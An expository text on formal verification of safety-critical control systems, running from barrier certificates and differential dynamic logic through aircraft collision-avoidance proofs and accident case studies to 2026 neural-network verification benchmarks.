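Another method does not follow the motion at all. It looks for a function B of the state that acts as a fence between the starting states and the unsafe ones. A function is a barrier certificate if it meets three conditions:

- B ≤ 0 in every starting state.
- B > 0 in every unsafe state.
- B never increases as the system moves, so its rate of change is at most zero.

If the system has several modes, a jump between them also must not take B from zero or below to a positive value. Together, these conditions mean that the system can never cross the fence.

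For the braking car, B = v² − 2b(m − x) works. B ≤ 0 for a car that starts with enough room to stop, and B > 0 for one that is still moving when it reaches the obstacle or has gone past it. While the car brakes, B changes at a rate of 2v × (−b) + 2b × v = 0, so it stays constant. If the car is travelling at 20 m/s with 45 metres available and brakes at 5 m/s², B stays at 400 − 450 = −50, and the car stops with 50/10 = 5 metres remaining.

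The certificate also accounts for the delay. While the car accelerates at 2 m/s², B rises at the rate 14v, so it increases by 14 × 2.01 = 28.14 in 0.1 seconds. The controller may therefore let the car accelerate only if B is −28.14 or lower. Dividing 28.14 by 2b gives the extra 2.8 metres.

Finding B is the hard part for more complicated systems. Tools commonly represent B as a polynomial with unknown coefficients, then use numerical optimization to search for coefficients that meet the conditions. If the search fails, the system may still be safe, because a higher-degree polynomial or another kind of function might work.

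### Proof in differential dynamic logic

The third method is to write the car and its controller as one formula and prove it with a theorem prover. Differential dynamic logic, which André Platzer developed in the 2000s, extends ordinary program logic with differential equations. Its theorem prover is KeYmaera X. In this logic, the formula p → [α]q means that if the system α starts in a state where p holds, q holds wherever α ends. For positive b and ε, and A at least zero, the claim about the car is

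v ≥ 0 ∧ v² ≤ 2b(m − x) → [(((?C; a := A) ∪ a := −b); t := 0; {x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε})*] x ≤ m.

Here C is the controller's condition for accelerating, and the other symbols have these meanings:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ?C; a := A | Accelerate, but only if C holds |
| ∪ | Do either what stands before it or what stands after it |
| {x′ = v, …} | Let the car move according to these equations |
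| & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε | Stop the motion before the car reverses or more than ε seconds pass |
| * | Repeat the whole cycle any number of times |

The proof uses v² ≤ 2b(m − x) as its invariant and has four parts:

1. The invariant holds at the start by assumption.
2. Braking preserves it, because both sides fall at the same rate.
3. Accelerating preserves it. After t seconds the speed is v + At and the car has travelled vt + ½At², so the invariant requires (v + At)² ≤ 2b(m − x − vt − ½At²). Multiplying out gives v² + (A + b)(At² + 2vt) ≤ 2b(m − x). The left side is largest when t = ε, and the condition is then exactly C.
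4. The invariant implies x ≤ m, because v² is never negative.

The proof holds for all values of b, A and ε, and for a drive of any length. The operator ∪ leaves the choice between accelerating and braking open, so the proof also covers a controller that brakes earlier than necessary. A runtime monitor can check C to determine when to switch from a controller that has not been proved safe to a fallback that brakes.

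KeYmaera X breaks such a formula into smaller ones until only statements about real numbers remain, and passes these to an algebra program. An algorithm can decide all statements built from addition, multiplication and comparison of real numbers, but its running time grows very quickly with the number of variables. People therefore often have to simplify the arithmetic.

### What the tools could handle in 2026

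Since 2017 the developers of these tools have compared them each year in a friendly competition called ARCH-COMP. The tools do much better on linear systems than on nonlinear ones. In a linear system, every rate of change is a weighted sum of the variables and inputs. Over a fixed time, such a system turns a flat-sided set of states into another flat-sided set, which a tool can calculate directly. Nonlinear motion bends the set, so the tool has to approximate it again at each step, and the errors accumulate.

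The figures below come from the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Reports* on linear systems (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) and nonlinear systems (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026). CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, was the only tool to solve all of these problems.

| Problem | Type | Continuous variables | CORA's time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat spreading through a block | Linear | 125,000 | 1,193 |
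| Randomly generated system | Linear | 5,000 | 27 |
| Vehicle powertrain with play between its parts | Linear in each mode | 51 | 227 |
| Car following a planned path | Nonlinear | 10 | 152 |
| Enzyme reactions, largest set of starting states | Nonlinear | 7 | 248 |
| Two coupled oscillators | Nonlinear | 5 | 571 |
| Power grid during and after a fault | Nonlinear | 15, plus 27 fixed by algebraic equations | 299 |

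No tool finished the million-variable version of the heat problem. The heat problem is also unusually easy for its size, because it has no inputs and never changes mode. Mode changes can make even a small system difficult. On a linear model of a spacecraft approaching a station, with four continuous variables, CORA took 11 seconds when the spacecraft aborted its approach at a fixed time and 239 seconds when the abort could come at any moment in the first four hours.

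The random systems best show what an ordinary user could achieve, because developers do not see them in advance. On most other problems, developers choose the settings by hand. For the coupled oscillators, CORA's developers cut the set of starting states into 13 pieces and added two artificial mode changes. Geretti and colleagues report that the computed set would "explode in size" without the mode changes. Another tool, Ariadne, could not finish this problem in a reasonable time.

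In one problem, the concentrations of three chemicals always add up to the same total. The tools that compute reachable sets needed between 25 seconds and almost two hours to bound that total for the first 40 seconds of the reaction. KeYmaera X proved in 0.2 seconds that the total never changes, whatever the reaction rates. On the enzyme problem, however, KeYmaera X needed 23 million proof steps to cover only the first 0.1 time units of the required 20.

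PRoTECT, a tool that searches for barrier certificates, took 4.4 seconds to prove that the enzyme system stays safe for unlimited time. It also found a certificate for the oscillators, but its numerical solver met the conditions only to within 10⁻⁷, which leaves a small gap in the proof. PRoTECT cannot yet handle changes of mode.

### NASA's proofs about keeping aircraft apart

NASA's Langley Research Center began studying aircraft separation because air traffic planners wanted to give automation a larger role. According to Goodloe, researchers there often had to use the interactive prover PVS because automatic tools could not handle continuous mathematics. The standard they worked with requires aircraft to stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. A conflict is a predicted violation of this standard.

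In one of Langley's designs, each aircraft calculates six ways to avoid a conflict: turn left or right, speed up or slow down, climb or descend. The aircraft do not negotiate, and no rule gives one of them priority. Langley proved two properties of this algorithm. Let s be the position of aircraft A relative to B, v_A and v_B their current velocities, and v_A′ and v_B′ the new velocities that the algorithm proposes.

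- **Independence:** if only A manoeuvres, there is no conflict at position s with relative velocity v_A′ − v_B.
- **Coordination:** if both manoeuvre, there is no conflict at position s with relative velocity v_A′ − v_B′.

Independence does not imply coordination, because a maneuver that avoids a collision when one aircraft acts alone may fail when both act. In the same way, two people who meet in a corridor can each avoid the other by stepping aside, but they still collide if both step towards the same wall. To prove coordination, the researchers split the problem into nine cases, according to whether each aircraft changes its vertical speed, ground speed or direction. The four cases in which one aircraft changes its vertical speed and the other changes its ground speed or direction were easy, and the other five were harder.

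To avoid repeating this work for every new algorithm, the researchers built a framework called ACCoRD, in which they proved once that all manoeuvres meeting a certain criterion are safe. The designer of a new algorithm then only has to prove that its manoeuvres meet the criterion. Airlines could use different algorithms and their aircraft would still be coordinated, though this would require international agreement on the criterion.

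Many of these proofs reduce to inequalities between polynomials, so Langley also built tools for proving such inequalities. One test problem was to find the minimum of a polynomial in eight variables, each confined to an interval. Langley researchers proved that the minimum lies between −1.7435 and −1.7434, using exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. Goodloe reports that none of the existing approaches could solve the problem. NASA has since produced DAIDALUS, a library of formally verified algorithms that help unmanned aircraft detect and avoid other traffic, and has added differential dynamic logic to PVS.

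### ACAS X: proving when advice is safe

Langley's researchers could design their algorithms with proof in mind. The collision-avoidance system ACAS X was harder to verify because its designers had optimized it for performance. The FAA developed ACAS X to succeed TCAS, the system that warns airline pilots of other aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues analysed ACAS X with FAA funding in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016).

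ACAS X tries to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. It gives only vertical advice, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". It chooses this advice from a large table of scores, which engineers calculated in advance from a probabilistic model of encounters. The model assigns a large penalty to a near collision and a small one to each alert, because pilots lose confidence in a system that interrupts them too often. (For ACAS Xu, a version for unmanned aircraft, researchers replaced such tables with neural networks.)

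The table defines about 29 million regions in a five-dimensional space, too many to include in a hybrid model, so Jeannin and colleagues left it out of the proof. They worked out where the other aircraft (the intruder) would have to be for each piece of advice to be safe, and proved these safe regions correct in KeYmaera X. They then compared the safe regions with the table.

Their reasoning resembles the argument about the car. Suppose the advice is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more until reaching this rate, and then climbs at least that fast. The lowest path allowed is therefore a curve followed by a straight line. If the intruder stays clear below this path, it also stays clear of every higher one. After t seconds on the straight part, an aircraft that began in level flight has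 climbed at least

25t − 25²/(2 × 8.04) feet,

where 8.04 feet per second squared is a quarter of gravity. This reaches 100 feet after about 5.6 seconds. If the intruder is flying level at the same height, the advice is safe when the aircraft are more than 5.6 seconds from coming within 500 feet horizontally. A slower response needs more time, and the full model also allows the pilot to steer the wrong way, within a limit, before complying.

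Real encounters are rarely head-on, but Jeannin and colleagues proved that they can treat any encounter between two aircraft in straight flight as head-on. If the aircraft would miss each other horizontally by n feet, the 500-foot radius shrinks to √(500² − n²). For example, a 300-foot miss gives a radius of 400 feet.

The researchers wrote each safe region in two ways. The first requires the intruder to be clear at every moment along the worst path, which suits a proof. The second is a list of explicit inequalities that a computer can check quickly. They proved the two equivalent. Some statements about real numbers had 18 variables, and simplifying the arithmetic took most of the effort.

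### What the comparison found

In the version that Jeannin and colleagues examined, the table stores scores for 648 billion combinations of positions, speeds and previous advice. Checking these combinations took about eight days on a cluster with 480 processor cores. The researchers counted a combination as a counterexample if the table's advice failed the safety condition but some other advice would have met it.

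In one counterexample, an aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute. An intruder 600 feet above it is descending at 1,500 feet per minute, and they will pass each other in 20 seconds. If the first aircraft keeps climbing, it passes about 560 feet above the intruder, but ACAS X advises it not to climb. If the pilot immediately levels off with a vertical acceleration of a quarter of gravity, the aircraft rises another 68 feet and the intruder passes only about 32 feet above it, unless ACAS X changes its advice in time. The ACAS X team had independently found the same behaviour through simulation and was already correcting it.

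The comparison produced about 15 billion counterexamples among the 196 billion combinations with no earlier advice in force. Most did not alarm the designers. ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later if necessary, whereas the first safety condition required every piece of advice to remain safe if the pilot followed it forever. The designers told the researchers that this condition was too strict.

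Jeannin and colleagues then defined advice as "safeable" if it is already safe or if later advice can still make it safe. Under this condition, the number of counterexamples fell to between 32 million and 899 million, at most 0.14% of all combinations, depending on how quickly and sharply they assumed pilots would respond. This percentage is not the probability of receiving bad advice, because some combinations are much more common in flight than others.

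These cases deserve more attention because later advice may come too late to prevent a near collision. In one, both aircraft are descending, and the intruder is 300 feet higher but descending faster. ACAS X advises the lower aircraft to maintain its descent. If the pilot takes five seconds to respond and new advice takes effect two seconds later, even the strongest advice in either direction comes too late. Advice to climb at the outset would have prevented the near collision. The researchers gave such cases to the ACAS X developers as test scenarios.

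A counterexample does not prove that ACAS X is dangerous, because the conditions are sufficient for safety but not always necessary. A table entry that passes does not guarantee safety in flight either, because the researchers checked only the stored points, while ACAS X interpolates between them, and they assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds. They therefore describe the comparison as a thorough test of the table, not a verification of it.

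The theorems also assume that both aircraft fly straight when seen from above and that the intruder keeps a constant vertical speed. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, argue that such severe restrictions on the intruder limit what the earlier analyses guarantee in real encounters. They model the encounter as a game, so a proof must account for an intruder whose choices the pilot cannot predict.

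## What proofs leave uncovered, as shown by failures in service

The theorems about ACAS X do not cover an intruder that turns. Every proof similarly depends on unproved assumptions, and errors can remain in four places even after a tool reports that the proof is complete.

| Where the error lies | Example for the reactor trip system |
|---|---|
| The requirement | The specified limit is 165 bar, but the reactor needs to trip at 160 |
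| The model of the physical world | Pressure can rise faster than the model allows |
| The unproved parts underneath | The compiler mistranslates the comparison, or a faulty chip corrupts the limit |
| The proof tool | A bug makes the prover accept a false theorem |

Fetzer argued that no proof can guarantee what a physical machine will do. His argument concerns the model and the underlying components, whereas accidents provide more evidence about requirements. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reports wide agreement among specialists that when software contributes to an accident, the program has usually done what its designers specified, and the specification was wrong.

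Accidents involving three airliner designs illustrate this. The manufacturers had relied on reviews, simulation and tests instead of proofs of the code, so the accidents are not failures of verified software. But the investigations describe the requirements in enough detail to judge whether a proof would have caught the fault.

### A requirement that was too narrow

On 7 October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when its flight-control computers suddenly pushed the nose down. The movement threw people who weren't wearing seat belts against the ceiling and injured at least 119 people, 12 of them seriously.

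The ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) traces the movement to false readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. A wing stalls if this angle becomes too large, so the computers lower the nose automatically. Three units supply the angle. Designers usually guard against one bad unit by taking the middle of the three values, but two of the A330's sensors are close together on the right side of the aircraft, and a sideslip can mislead both in the same way. Airbus instead used the average of units 1 and 2, with three rules:

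1. If unit 1 or 2 differs too much from the middle value, use the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
2. If the difference lasts for more than one second, ignore that unit for the rest of the flight.
3. After the 1.2 seconds, accept the next readings from units 1 and 2 without comparing them with the third.

During the flight, unit 1 began to send brief false values, or spikes. The table simplifies the sequence that Airbus reconstructed by simulation.

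| Time | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Value the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first spike | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 seconds, first spike begins | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3° (stored) |
| 0.5 seconds, first spike is over | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° (stored) |
| 1.2 seconds, second spike | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° |

Airbus had added the 1.2-second rule late in development to fix a different problem, found on a test flight in December 1991. The stated requirement was that the aircraft must behave acceptably if one unit's value "runs away", meaning it rises or falls steadily. The program met this requirement, because a runaway value triggers the first rule and then the second, so a proof that it did would have succeeded without revealing the fault.

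Airbus had written the functional requirements in SAO, a graphical language with exactly defined symbols, and generated much of the code from them automatically. This made translation errors less likely, but the formal notation did not keep the faulty rule out of the requirements, and code generation copied it into the program.

The fault would have been exposed by a stronger requirement that no single unit may cause a nose-down command, whatever values it sends. To check this, a model checker would try every sequence of good and bad readings, including two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The computers compared the units 25 times a second, so the model would need a countdown of 30 steps and a count of up to 25 consecutive bad readings. If each reading is either "good" or "bad", the model has fewer than 2,000 states, which is very few for a model checker.

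The ATSB doubted that automated analysis would have found the problem, because the techniques it reviewed start from a list of known equipment failures, and nobody had listed repeated spikes. This objection does not apply to a model in which a faulty unit can send anything, as SIFT's designers assumed of a faulty processor. The ATSB thought engineers could probably have found the fault by systematically examining all types of input, especially where the program switches between modes. A model checker automates that kind of examination.

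Someone would still have had to write down the stronger requirement. Airbus had assumed that no single unit could cause trouble, but the ATSB found no evidence that anyone had stated this formally. Service experience gave no warning, since this was the only such event in 28 million flight hours. The observed rate, less than 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, was within the limit that certification guidance set for an event of this severity. Airbus has since redesigned the algorithm so that bad data from any one unit cannot affect it, according to a separate ATSB safety notice (2011).

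### Wrong assumptions about runways and pilots

In other accidents, the requirement was based on a mistaken assumption about the world. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain with a strong tailwind, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died.

The A320's software had to prevent some braking devices from operating in the air. This danger was real. Rushby mentions a Lauda Air Boeing 767 that crashed in 1991, killing 223 people, after a thrust reverser activated in flight. Thrust reversers redirect an engine's thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the conditions that the A320's software checked:

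- **Ground spoilers**, panels that reduce the wings' lift and so put more weight on the wheels, could extend if both main landing-gear legs carried at least 6,300 kilograms, or if the wheels on both legs were turning faster than 72 knots.
- **Thrust reversers** could operate only if both legs were compressed.

The pilots had heard warnings of sudden wind changes, so they approached about 20 knots faster than normal. They also banked right against a crosswind. The right leg touched down 770 metres along the runway, but the left leg did not register contact until nine seconds and 755 metres later. Until then neither condition held, and the crew had no way to override them.

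After first contact, 2,030 metres of runway remained. The aircraft was moving at 87.5 m/s and later slowed at an average of 2.1 m/s². At that rate it would have needed 87.5² / (2 × 2.1), or about 1,820 metres, to stop. Immediate braking might have kept it on the runway, although this rough calculation assumes the tyres would have gripped equally well from the start. The Main Commission named the crew's decisions as the cause, because the tailwind was well above the aircraft's limit and the pilots could still have abandoned the landing. It listed the braking design as a contributing factor and recommended that Airbus study an emergency override.

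A proof that the program followed its conditions would have succeeded here too. To find the problem, engineers would also have had to require that the spoilers become available soon after the aircraft touches the runway, and check this against a model in which an aircraft can land on one leg and its tyres can slide on water. The program would have met both requirements in a model where every landing quickly compresses both legs.

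The Mars Polar Lander was probably destroyed in 1999 because its computer responded to a landing that had not happened, the opposite of the A320 computers' failure to recognize a real one. A jolt in a landing leg led the software to shut down the engine. *NASA Langley's Research and Technology-Transfer Program in Formal Methods* (Butler, Carreño and colleagues, 2002) attributes the loss to an incomplete software requirement.

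The Boeing 737 MAX accidents involved assumptions about people. One aircraft crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Boeing had added a function called MCAS to make the aircraft handle more like earlier 737s at high angles of attack. With the flaps retracted and the autopilot off, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to lower the nose when a single angle-of-attack sensor gave a high reading. In both accidents the sensor's reading was wrong, and MCAS lowered the nose repeatedly. The aircraft had a second sensor, but MCAS did not compare the two.

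MCAS did what Boeing had specified, so a proof against its specification would not have revealed the danger. A proof of the stronger requirement from the Qantas case would have failed at once, since one false reading was enough to activate MCAS. But Boeing's engineers already knew that MCAS used one sensor, and they accepted this because they expected pilots to recognize a malfunction and counter it quickly. Indonesia's accident investigators concluded in 2019 that the assumptions about pilots' responses had been incorrect. A proof that the whole aircraft was safe would have needed a model of the pilots, and a model built on Boeing's assumptions could have supported the wrong conclusion. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both sensors and limited how often it can act.

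### Hardware, networks and compilers

The unit that sent the false readings on the Qantas flight had a different kind of fault, which sometimes made it attach the label of one measurement to the value of another. The ATSB traced this to the unit's processor module and considered a software bug unlikely, but could not determine what triggered it. One possibility was a high-energy particle striking a chip. The fault appeared only three times in 128 million hours of operation. A proof of the unit's program would normally assume that the processor works, so it would not have covered this failure.

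The most detailed count of errors around verified code comes from a study of server software. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research systems that keep copies of data consistent across several machines. It found 16 bugs, although each system had a machine-checked proof.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
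|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could report success for an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | One specification did not require servers to carry out each request only once |
| Verified protocols | 0 | None |

These connecting parts were typically only a few hundred lines long, but they contained important assumptions. One proof assumed that the network delivers every message exactly once. The servers used a protocol that can lose or repeat messages, so an old update could overwrite a newer one. In a control system, the code that reads sensors and commands motors has a similar role.

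Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the verified systems after searching for more than eight months, though they knew of many in mature systems without proofs. This is strong evidence for the proofs. Jones (2017), in a mailing-list message titled *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, objects that the fair comparison is with systems checked by other methods with the same effort. Fonseca and colleagues did not make that comparison, so their study cannot show that proof was the best use of the effort.

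Proving only the design correct gives less protection. Raft, a protocol used in one of the three systems, has a formal specification, yet Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* describes bugs in programs that implement it. Antithesis sells testing software, so it has an interest in such findings, but it also says that programmers would make far more mistakes without a formal specification.

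Compilers allow a more direct comparison, because testers can give the same programs to verified and unverified compilers. Yang, Chen and colleagues spent three years testing compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). They reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program.

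CompCert, the compiler that Framatome uses for reactor protection, did much better. The errors the testers found in it were outside the proved translation steps. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, they had found no wrong-code errors in its development version. *A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) reports this result on Richard Lipton's blog. Lipton had co-written the attack on program verification forty years earlier.

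Later tests showed less difference between the compilers. Regehr, one of the Csmith researchers, ran a million random programs through each of two newer versions of CompCert and found no errors. GCC, a widely used compiler without such a proof, mistranslated one program in the first million and none in the second. A million runs without an error rule out only failure rates above about three in a million, with 95% confidence, so this test could no longer show which compiler was better. CompCert's proof also covers programs that Csmith would never generate.

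### Errors in the proof tools

The evidence about proof tools comes from tests and code reviews, not accidents. Fonseca and colleagues found three bugs in these tools, two of which could have made an incorrect program appear verified. Those two were in the software that runs the prover and reports its result. The study did not examine the provers themselves, so it provides little evidence of how often their logic fails.

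Csmith also exposed errors in Frama-C, a French tool for analysing C programs. Frama-C's developers announced in *We have a Csmith-proof framework* (2011) that Csmith could no longer find any. They added that during the same period they had fixed other bugs that Csmith had missed.

An analyser and a compiler can also both work correctly but arrange data in memory differently, in which case the analyser's result may not apply to the program that runs. Frama-C's *Explaining why Csmith matters even more than previously anticipated* (2011) reports that compilers differ in how they arrange some tightly packed data, and that none of the arrangements is wrong.

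### Does writing a specification expose the errors?

Defenders of formal methods reply that engineers find many mistakes in requirements by writing them precisely, before proving anything. After the Warsaw accident, Ladkin's *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams* translated the flight manual's description of the brakes into a formal notation, which helped identify ambiguities and omissions. But the manual was written for pilots, so the same defects may not have been in Airbus's own requirements.

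The SHOLIS helicopter project gives defenders of formal methods better evidence, because proofs about its specification exposed 50 faults that two reviews had missed. But that count does not show how many mistakes remained, and later system tests found some.

Many of the SHOLIS faults were contradictions or missing cases, which logic can detect without any knowledge of ships or helicopters. The A320's braking conditions had neither problem, because every combination of load and wheel speed led to a definite result. The A330's rules were already in a formal language, and MCAS's dependence on one sensor was a deliberate choice. Writing the requirements more precisely would probably not have prevented any of these accidents on its own. For tasks such as recognizing a pedestrian in a camera image, engineers have no precise requirement to examine.

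To find errors of this kind, engineers must ask what else could happen to the aircraft, and their answers depend on their experience and imagination. The ATSB found very little research on how designers and safety analysts do this or why they miss things, compared with the enormous effort aviation has put into studying the mistakes of pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics.

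## Proving properties of neural networks, 2017 to 2026

A neural network computes its output from numbers that a training program has adjusted to fit examples, so nobody writes down the rules it follows. Since 2017 researchers have tested proof tools on a set of networks made for ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. The table of scores for ACAS Xu is more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too much for certified aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes.

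Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It calculates a score for each of five pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. Six layers, with 300 units in total, connect the inputs to the scores. Each unit adds up weighted values from the previous layer and a constant, then applies ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

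The proofs at Darlington and on Paris line 14 relied on matching requirements to code, such as a table row to a branch of the program. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, and no group of them corresponds to "turn right if the intruder comes from the left". An analyser such as Astrée could rule out overflows in the network's arithmetic, but it could not show that the network's advice was correct.

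The second problem is the number of ways the ReLU units can be on or off. A unit is on when it receives a positive number. For any one combination, the network reduces to a linear formula, and standard methods quickly find its highest and lowest outputs. But 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

### Reluplex

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that a tool can skip most combinations of "on" and "off" ReLUs. It builds on the simplex method, which looks for values that satisfy linear equations and limits by repeatedly adjusting a variable that is outside its limits. Reluplex treats the values before and after each ReLU as two variables and temporarily allows them to violate the ReLU function. It repairs these violations one at a time, and considers the "on" and "off" cases separately only after repairing the same unit five times. It also keeps recalculating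 the range of each value, which often shows that a unit must be on or must be off. Splitting about 10% of the units into cases was often enough to settle the rest.

To prove a property, Reluplex searches for an input that violates it. If the search ends without finding one, the property holds for every input in the stated region. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, including these:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
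|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| With an intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (first of two versions) | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
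| With an intruder near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| With a large vertical separation and "weak left" as the last advice, the network repeats it or gives "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

The first property took about 37,000 splits per network, a tiny fraction of 2³⁰⁰. On eight simpler problems with a limit of four hours each, Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each, while the best of five general-purpose solvers solved three.

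The two false properties had different explanations. The last one listed exposed a real disagreement between a network and the original table. Simulations had also revealed this disagreement, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining. The 35 failures of the second property were acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away, so the requirement was wrong. Engineers could recognize this because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds, which let them picture each counterexample as two aircraft in the sky.

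These proofs concern single pieces of advice. Katz and colleagues suggested combining them with the earlier ACAS X proof to show that following the advice prevents collisions.

### Bounds and splitting

Most of today's best tools calculate bounds on a network's output and split the problem when the bounds are too loose. For example, a tiny network has one input x between −1 and 1, and two units that both compute ReLU(x). The output y is the first unit minus the second, so it is always 0. Suppose a tool has to prove that y never exceeds 0.1.

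- **Intervals.** Each unit's value lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between −1 and 1. This is too loose because the intervals do not record that both units depend on the same x.
- **Linear bounds.** For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most 0.5x + 0.5 and at least 0.5x. Using the upper line for the first unit and the lower line for the second gives y ≤ (0.5x + 0.5) − 0.5x = 0.5. By symmetry, y is at least −0.5.
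- **Linear bounds after one split.** If x is negative or zero, both units are 0 and so is y. If x is positive, both units equal x, and y = x − x = 0. The bound is now exact, and the property is proved.

The split would not have rescued the intervals. For x between 0 and 1 they still put y between −1 and 1.

How tight the bounds are also depends on which lines the tool uses. Any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 lies below ReLU. With a slope of 0 instead of 0.5, the upper bound on y would be 1, no better than with intervals. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, adjusts these slopes automatically to tighten the bounds.

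Bound propagation extends the calculation to many layers. The tool writes the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's units, replaces each unit with its upper or lower line depending on the sign of its weight, and repeats this layer by layer until only the network's inputs remain. Units that are certainly on or off need no approximation. Graphics processors can run this calculation for thousands of cases at once. CORA and some other tools instead carry zonotopes forward through the layers. On the small example, the usual zonotope approximation also gives ±0.5.

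Branch-and-bound organizes the splitting:

1. Calculate bounds for the whole input region and stop if they prove the property.
2. Otherwise, choose a unit that could be on or off and create one case for each.
3. Calculate new bounds for each case and discard every case in which they prove the property.
4. Split the remaining cases again, until none are left, a real counterexample turns up or time runs out.

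Splitting the input ranges often works better for networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu's. Networks that take images have thousands of inputs, so tools usually split the units instead.

### How hard the problem is in principle

Checking a proposed counterexample only requires running the network on it, but finding one can be hard. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, by translating the logic problem 3-SAT into networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them.

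If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate the clause "a or b or c":

1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c)).

The result is 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and 0 if none is. For "not c", the network uses 1 − c. It then adds the results for all n clauses, and two more units per variable keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. If the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, the sum can reach n only if the formula can be satisfied. Katz and colleagues allow a small margin for inputs that are only close. So a tool that could quickly verify every network could also quickly solve every 3-SAT problem, and P would equal NP.

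Until October 2026, many computer scientists believed the stronger Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. Because the translation uses so few units, the hypothesis implied that the worst-case time for verifying networks grows exponentially with the number of units. OpenAI's AI then refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The refutation removes this argument for exponential growth, but verification remains NP-complete. P versus NP, one of the main questions in mathematics, was still open in December 2026, and a fast method for verifying every network would settle it.

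The refutation does not directly provide a faster verifier either. The translation turns formulas into networks, but using a 3-SAT algorithm on a network requires turning the network into a formula. An ACAS Xu network has 13,000 multiplications, and a straightforward encoding would use about 1,000 logical variables for each, or about 13 million in total. Even an algorithm that took 2^√n steps for n variables could then need about 2³⁶⁰⁰ steps, far more than the 2³⁰⁰ cases it was meant to avoid. A better encoding or an algorithm designed for networks might do better.

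Worst cases also say little about the networks that engineers actually train.

### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared their tools every year since 2020 in the VNN-COMP competition. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool must either prove the property or produce a counterexample. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the tool α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

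| Networks | Parameters | Most problems solved by one tool |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Photo classifiers with 100 categories (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Photo classifiers with 200 categories (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 178 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with mostly two-valued weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45, all by counterexample |
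| VGG16, a large photo classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 of 200 (disputable), next best 123 |

Verification of the ACAS Xu networks has become much faster. In 2017, Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours per network on the first property in its results table and left four networks unsolved. In 2026, three tools each solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, and the winning tool solved many of them in about two seconds each. Part of the improvement comes from faster hardware, including graphics processors.

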